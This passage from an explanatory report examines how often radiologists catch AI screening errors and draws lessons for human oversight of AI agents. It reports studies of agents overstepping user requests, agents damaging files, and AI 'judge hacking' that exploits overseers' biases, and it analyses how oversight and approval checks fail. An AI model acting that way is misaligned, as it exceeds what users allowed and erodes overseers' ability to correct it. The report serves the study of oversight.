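| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

The Philips result of 65.7% is based on 35 cancers, with a confidence interval of 48% to 81%. But radiologists had found 94% of those cancers, so the images were readable. According to the software's maker, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the gap. Separate thresholds helped, but the researchers chose and tested them on the same mammograms, so the thresholds would probably do a little worse on new ones.

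The difference could also mislead radiologists who read images from both machines. A score of 28 is typical for a cancer on the Philips machine but falls below the best threshold for the Siemens one, so they might find a low Philips score reassuring. Blum and colleagues say programmes should warn radiologists about this and, if necessary, stop using the AI on that machine. A programme that looked only at the overall flag rate would have missed the problem.

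An AI update can lower the catch rate even when people read as well as before. Larsen and colleagues provide a real example in their comparison of Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts, with a score of 10 treated as a flag.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening that scored 10 | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
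| Interval cancers that scored 10 | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| All cancers that scored below 10 | 205 | 159 |
| Of these, found by the radiologists | 95 (46%) | 48 (30%) |

Both columns are based on the same readings by the same radiologists. The catch rate drops from 46% to 30% because the newer software flags more of the cancers that people also find. After an update, a programme could run both versions on the same examinations to see how much of any change in the catch rate came from the software.

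The new version also scored some cancers lower. Among cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10, while 11 fell below 10, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. Readers used to the old version might not expect such errors. The programme must also rescore its inserted cases after each update, since the new version may mark cancers that the old one missed.

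### Deciding whether people can stop reading a low-risk group

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how many more cancers a programme would miss if nobody read the examinations with low AI scores.

Their gross false omission rate is the share of unread examinations that show cancer. The net rate counts only the cancers that a radiologist would have caught. The adjusted net rate also gives credit for additional cancers that radiologists might find in the examinations they still read:

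adjusted net rate = (*L* − *q* × *M*) / *R*

*L* is the number of cancers lost because nobody reads the examination, and *M* is the number of cancers that radiologists used to miss in the examinations they still read. *q* is the share of *M* that they would now find, and *R* is the number of unread examinations.

Bernstein and colleagues applied this to 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre, scored by the open-source model Mirai. The break-even column shows *L* divided by *M*, which is the value of *q* at which the programme would miss no more cancers than before.

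| Mirai threshold | Reading saved | Cancers lost (*L*) | Earlier misses still read (*M*) | Break-even *q* | Needless recalls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% | 1,345 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% | 2,444 |
| 0.09 | 53% | 65 | 104 | 63% | 3,837 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | Not possible | 5,803 |

If *q* is 30%, with a threshold of 0.20 the programme misses 141 cancers it would have caught before and catches 20 it would have missed. That is a net increase of 121 missed cancers, or 0.14% of the 85,220 unread examinations. With a threshold of 0.05, it misses 30 it would have caught and catches about 39 it would have missed. The paper describes the result at 0.05 as a 36% cut in reading with no additional missed cancers.

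That conclusion depends on *q*, which nobody has measured. Bernstein and colleagues chose 30% only as an illustration. At the 0.05 threshold, removing the low-risk examinations raises the share with cancer only from 0.76% to 1.1%. This small increase gives little reason to expect radiologists to find nearly a quarter of the cancers they used to miss. If they found 10% of those cancers, the programme would miss 17 more cancers than before. They might do better if the AI also marked the remaining images. In Córdoba, the additional cancers found outnumbered those lost, but the radiologists there had AI support.

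The framework also assumes that past readings predict future ones, and it counted only cancers diagnosed within a year. It treats all cancers as equally serious and counts a cancer found in one woman as offsetting a cancer missed in another. A programme might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it should do so openly.

A cautious programme could start with a threshold that needs only a small *q* and raise the threshold only after measuring how its own readers perform. It should also keep sending a random share of the low-risk examinations to radiologists so that it can still measure *L*. At the 0.05 threshold, radiologists would find five cancers in about 7,000 of those examinations.

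### What the rules require

None of the rules described here requires a programme to show how often its readers catch the AI's errors. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* (Goh, Goh and colleagues, 2025) found few regulatory frameworks specific to breast screening.

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, the most direct rule on human oversight, requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so it would not oblige a screening programme to keep two human readers.

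These requirements will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that this date covers medical devices, which must also meet the existing device rules. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act. The Act would then apply to them only to a limited extent, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. Article 14 may therefore never fully cover screening software.

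Even if it does, nobody has settled what "effectively" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on makers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to support the rules for high-risk AI had appeared, and it covers quality management. A maker could perhaps comply by providing warnings and training, without measuring whether either works.

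The European breast screening guidelines recommend keeping two human readers, and the NHS breast programme requires them, but neither sets how often those readers must catch AI errors. The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review on eye screening comes closer by suggesting that a trial measure how graders' behaviour changes when software reads first, though it doesn't make this a condition for routine use.

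American regulators already allow eye screening without a human reader, but Bernstein and colleagues say that policy and regulation would have to change significantly before a clinic could leave mammograms unread by a human. They suggest that a regulator could require a study of radiologists reading with and without the AI, and then set the threshold so that the programme as a whole misses no more cancers than before.

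## What the evidence implies for human oversight of more capable AI

Screening is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured how often people correct an AI's mistakes, so its results are relevant to anyone planning human oversight of other AI systems. Some of those systems are agents, which carry out tasks by running code, sending messages or spending money, often after asking a person's permission.

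There is a simple, pessimistic argument from screening to more capable AI. Screening readers have training, can do the task without the AI, and eventually learn who had the disease, yet they still miss many of the AI's errors. People who oversee a system more capable than they are will have fewer of these advantages, so they will miss more errors.

### Testing the argument step by step

The first premise is mostly true, but later diagnoses help the people who evaluate the readers more than the readers themselves. Readers encounter too few of the AI's misses to learn from experience how often it fails. An overseer in another field who never learns the correct answers may therefore not be much worse off than a radiologist, but nobody will be able to tell how well that overseer is doing.

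The second premise is true of missed cancers but much less true of false alarms. In London, arbitrators removed 74% of the AI's false alarms. Norwegian radiologists found only 47% of the cancers the AI missed, and readers in the British eye-tracking experiment found 39% of the cancers it missed when they could see its output. But some of the missed cancers were invisible on the mammogram, so even a better reader would not have caught them.

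Extending the argument to more capable systems is its weakest step, because it assumes that someone who is worse than the AI at a task must also be bad at spotting its mistakes. Screening partly tests this assumption, since AI already outperforms individual readers on some measures. In the NHS data, Google's system flagged more of the cancers than the first human reader did, with only slightly more false alarms. Yet in Stockholm, adding one radiologist to the AI found 15 cancers that the AI had not flagged, though it also led to 695 more recalls. A weaker overseer can catch the AI's errors if the two make different mistakes.

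How well people can oversee AI also depends on whether checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply them to see if they are right. Radiologists have no such shortcut with mammograms, since the only way to check that the AI hasn't missed a cancer is to read the image again. People overseeing other AI systems will sometimes have an easier job, for example when they can run a program to see whether it works. When they must judge a long-term plan or expert advice, they may have no shortcut either.

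### What an objection is worth when the AI is usually right

Suppose a reader objects to 40% of the AI's wrong judgements and 5% of its right ones. Each judgement is yes or no, so overturning a wrong one makes it right. The table shows what happens to 10,000 judgements by a weaker AI and 10,000 by a better one.

| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements | 1,000 | 100 |
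| Wrong judgements the reader objects to | 400 | 40 |
| Right judgements the reader objects to | 450 | 495 |
| Share of objections that are right | 47% | 7.5% |
| Wrong decisions if every objection is final | 1,050 | 555 |

The reader is equally good in both columns. With the better AI, however, about 12 of every 13 objections are mistaken, and a final human veto raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 555. In general, if the reader objects to a share *c* of wrong judgements and a share *w* of right ones, and the AI's error rate is *e*, then

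share of objections that are right = *c* × *e* / (*c* × *e* + *w* × (1 − *e*))

Giving a human reader the final veto reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the AI's error rate, *e*, is greater than *w* / (*c* + *w*), where *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the reader corrects and *w* is the share of its correct decisions that the reader wrongly overturns. For this reader, the threshold is 11%.

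This doesn't mean that people should lose the right to object. Only about 5% of the American women whom radiologists recall have cancer, and programmes accept that because a recall leads to further tests and a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall. By the same reasoning, if an AI errs 1% of the time and its errors do more than about 12 times as much harm as mistaken objections, even a final veto is worth having. A veto that only delays an irreversible action could easily meet that condition, while one that replaces a good routine decision with a bad one probably wouldn't.

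The bigger danger may be that readers learn to stop disagreeing with the AI. German radiologists might do this if they noticed that nearly every woman they recalled despite the AI's normal tag was healthy.

A less drastic response is to object only when very sure. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this kind of choice. The reader in the example has a d′ (the ability to tell right judgements from wrong ones) of 1.39. If that stays fixed, greater or lesser readiness to object gives these results for the AI that errs 1% of the time:

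| Readiness to object | Wrong judgements caught | Right judgements objected to | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 0.5% | 19% |
| As in the example | 40% | 5% | 7.5% |
| High | 60% | 13% | 4.5% |

The cautious reader is right more often but misses 88% of the errors. Telling overseers to beware of automation bias, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act in effect requires, could just move them down the table, where readers catch more errors but are right less often. To improve on both measures, overseers need better information, more time or more skill.

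The calculation also assumes that the reader catches the same share of errors with every AI. This probably overstates the share caught with a better AI, because its remaining errors tend to be harder to catch, as they were with the newer version of Transpara.

A lower error rate may not mean fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

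### What people do when an agent asks permission

The assumed rates of 40% and 5% are fairly close to what one experiment found. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

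The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions in which the agent overstepped and about 6% of the 11 actions that the task required. At those rates, 53% of objections would be right if an agent overstepped in 10% of its actions, but only about 9% would be right if it overstepped in 1%.

Not every approval was necessarily a failure by the participants. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling. Some presumably thought the call was a good idea, and nothing real was at stake.

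In a second group, another AI model selected which actions needed a person's approval. It filtered well, sending participants all seven oversteps and only three of the required actions, but they still approved 46% of the oversteps. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps it asked about. This group blocked the fewest oversteps, about 40%.

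Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in real use, people approve 97% of the permission requests made by Claude Code, a programming agent. As with the Spanish doctors who agreed with nearly all the AI's negative results, this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

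Anthropic also ran a more direct test, like inserting known cancers into a radiologist's workload. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

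| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's. As in mammography, the people and the automated system tended to miss the same cases. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

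Anthropic makes both the agent and the check, and it published the results to justify the change. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to care. In the announcement, Anthropic also didn't report how often the check or the testers blocked harmless commands in the study, so readers can't work out what share of the objections was right.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like a much steeper decline than English radiologists showed over 200 mammograms, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The gap could also arise because radiologists do nothing but read during a session, whereas a permission request interrupts someone trying to do something else. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans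 Out of the Loop*, stress this double role of user and overseer.

Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but more interruptions don't show that people stop the agent at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and some did so because the agent was slow.

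People overseeing an AI agent can also notice a harmful action too late to stop it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

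### Overseers who know less than the system

The people in these experiments could have understood most of what they approved. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the harder problem of supervising an AI that has more knowledge than its supervisor.

In experiments by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on factual questions, participants did worse when they questioned the model for more than one turn. They also found a less impressive explanation for the earlier success, which is that participants could have got good results just by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't,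 so its advantage shrinks as models improve.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own with GPT-4, telling participants that the model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people judged answers to questions outside their expertise. Showing them the model's arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Current systems are far more capable than GPT-4, and the gap in knowledge between people and AI has grown since, so the age of the study gives little reason to expect better oversight now.

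Debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them, has had better results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), hearing a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though they were still wrong more than two times in five. Hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Comparing judges' answers with their own earlier beliefs is a strength of the study because it excludes answers they already knew.

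Researchers can vary the gap in ability by using weaker AI models as overseers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is 400 Elo points behind, a gap that in chess would give the stronger player about 91% of the points. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate but only 10.0% when the overseer had to find a flaw hidden in computer code, and both rates fell further for stronger systems. These results support the last step of the pessimistic argument, at least for AI overseers in games, and show that the form of oversight can matter as much as the gap. However, people may not behave like weak models. In the 2026 debate study, most of the weaker models gained nothing comparable to what people gained.

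The broadest evidence on people comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses in tasks that required a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

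We would expect the second result, since a weaker overseer overturns many right answers. But the experiments measured average performance, and an organisation may want a human check mainly to prevent a few disasters, even if it makes ordinary decisions slightly worse. Recchia and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis found no overall loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

### Where the comparison with screening breaks down

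Screening is unusually hard because cancer is rare and a mammogram comes with no explanation. Overseers who encounter mistakes more often may stay more alert. Yan's participants encountered seven oversteps in 18 actions, while Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants blocked a much larger share of the oversteps than the testers did of the dangerous commands. This fits the prevalence effect, although the tasks and people differed too much to attribute the whole difference to rarity.

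Overseers of agents can also read a log, ask the agent to explain an action, run a test or have a second AI look for problems. Some agents pause to request clarification, whereas a mammography AI could at most pass an uncertain case to a radiologist. Anthropic reports that Claude Code pauses for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

How much this helps depends on whether people can find what matters in the extra material. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists noticing relevant cues as a precondition for successful monitoring, and warns that poor design or too little time can prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents' logs as long, dense and too fast to follow. They add that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that experienced developers often assume it will follow its plan. An explanation can then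 falsely reassure people, as the absence of a mark on a mammogram can.

Help from other AI systems has a similar limit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Saunders and colleagues in which larger models were better critics but produced answers that were harder to criticise. Which effect is larger will probably vary by task.

Other differences make oversight harder than screening. A radiologist answers one narrow question thousands of times a year, while someone overseeing an agent may have to judge both code and contracts in a single day. Tumours also don't adapt to get past a reader, whereas developers train many AI systems on human approval, which rewards whatever people accept, including errors they fail to notice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* calls it "judge hacking" when an AI exploits its judges' beliefs and biases.

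The correlation between human and AI errors, φ, was 0.41 in the Norwegian data. It would rise if training pushed an AI's remaining errors towards the ones people overlook. If φ rose to 0.6 while the radiologists and the AI each found as many cancers as before, the catch rate would fall from 47% to about 32%. Nobody has measured such a rise in screening, where the training data usually include biopsy results and do not depend only on what a reader approved.

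The most serious difference from screening may be that missed errors never come to light. Most dangerous cancers are eventually found, even if screening misses them. If an AI gives subtly bad advice on a policy or a research plan, there may be no later event, like an interval cancer, that exposes the mistake. The measured catch rate could then stay at a meaningless 100%, as it does in screening until the first missed cancers appear.

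### Should people review the AI's work or do separate work?

Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 40 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Drawing on research outside medicine, he argued that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm look acceptable without making it safer. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that a form of human oversight works before they rely on it.

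The evidence from screening supports requiring proof that human oversight works more than it supports the claim that people can't do the job. Radiologists dismiss most of the AI's false alarms and catch some of its misses. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also cites cases in which operators identified a system's errors. But the share of errors people catch varies so much with the task, the display and the type of error that a rule requiring "a human in the loop" is a poor guide to how many errors will get through.

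In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue that radiologists who review cases together with AI sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes ignore it when it is right. They propose dividing the work instead. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one of their models, in which AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

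Dividing cases between AI and people would avoid wasting people's attention on cases where they add little. Scotland's eye screening and the Córdoba trial follow the same logic. However, nobody would then catch the AI's errors in the cases it handles alone. A screening programme can estimate in advance how many errors would be missed by having people read the same cases, as Córdoba did. For a more capable AI working on problems that people can't judge reliably, that estimate would be least trustworthy where the AI's advantage was greatest. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar himself said of systems that could do the work of a senior medical resident, "We're not there yet."

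People and AI can also judge the same case separately before their answers are combined. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because doctors and AI made different errors. This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but doctors who diagnose separately can't defer to the AI. The approach needs people who can do the task themselves, so it suits screening better than the oversight of AI systems far more capable than their overseers.

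Planting errors is the screening method that transfers best to oversight in which people review an AI's work. The organisation knows the right answer for each error it plants, so it can measure how often overseers catch them without waiting for outcomes. It should also insert correct work and count how often overseers object to it, because the value of a veto depends on both rates. The results would still cover only errors that the organisation knows how to create and recognise, and the most worrying errors of a system more capable than its testers may be of other kinds.
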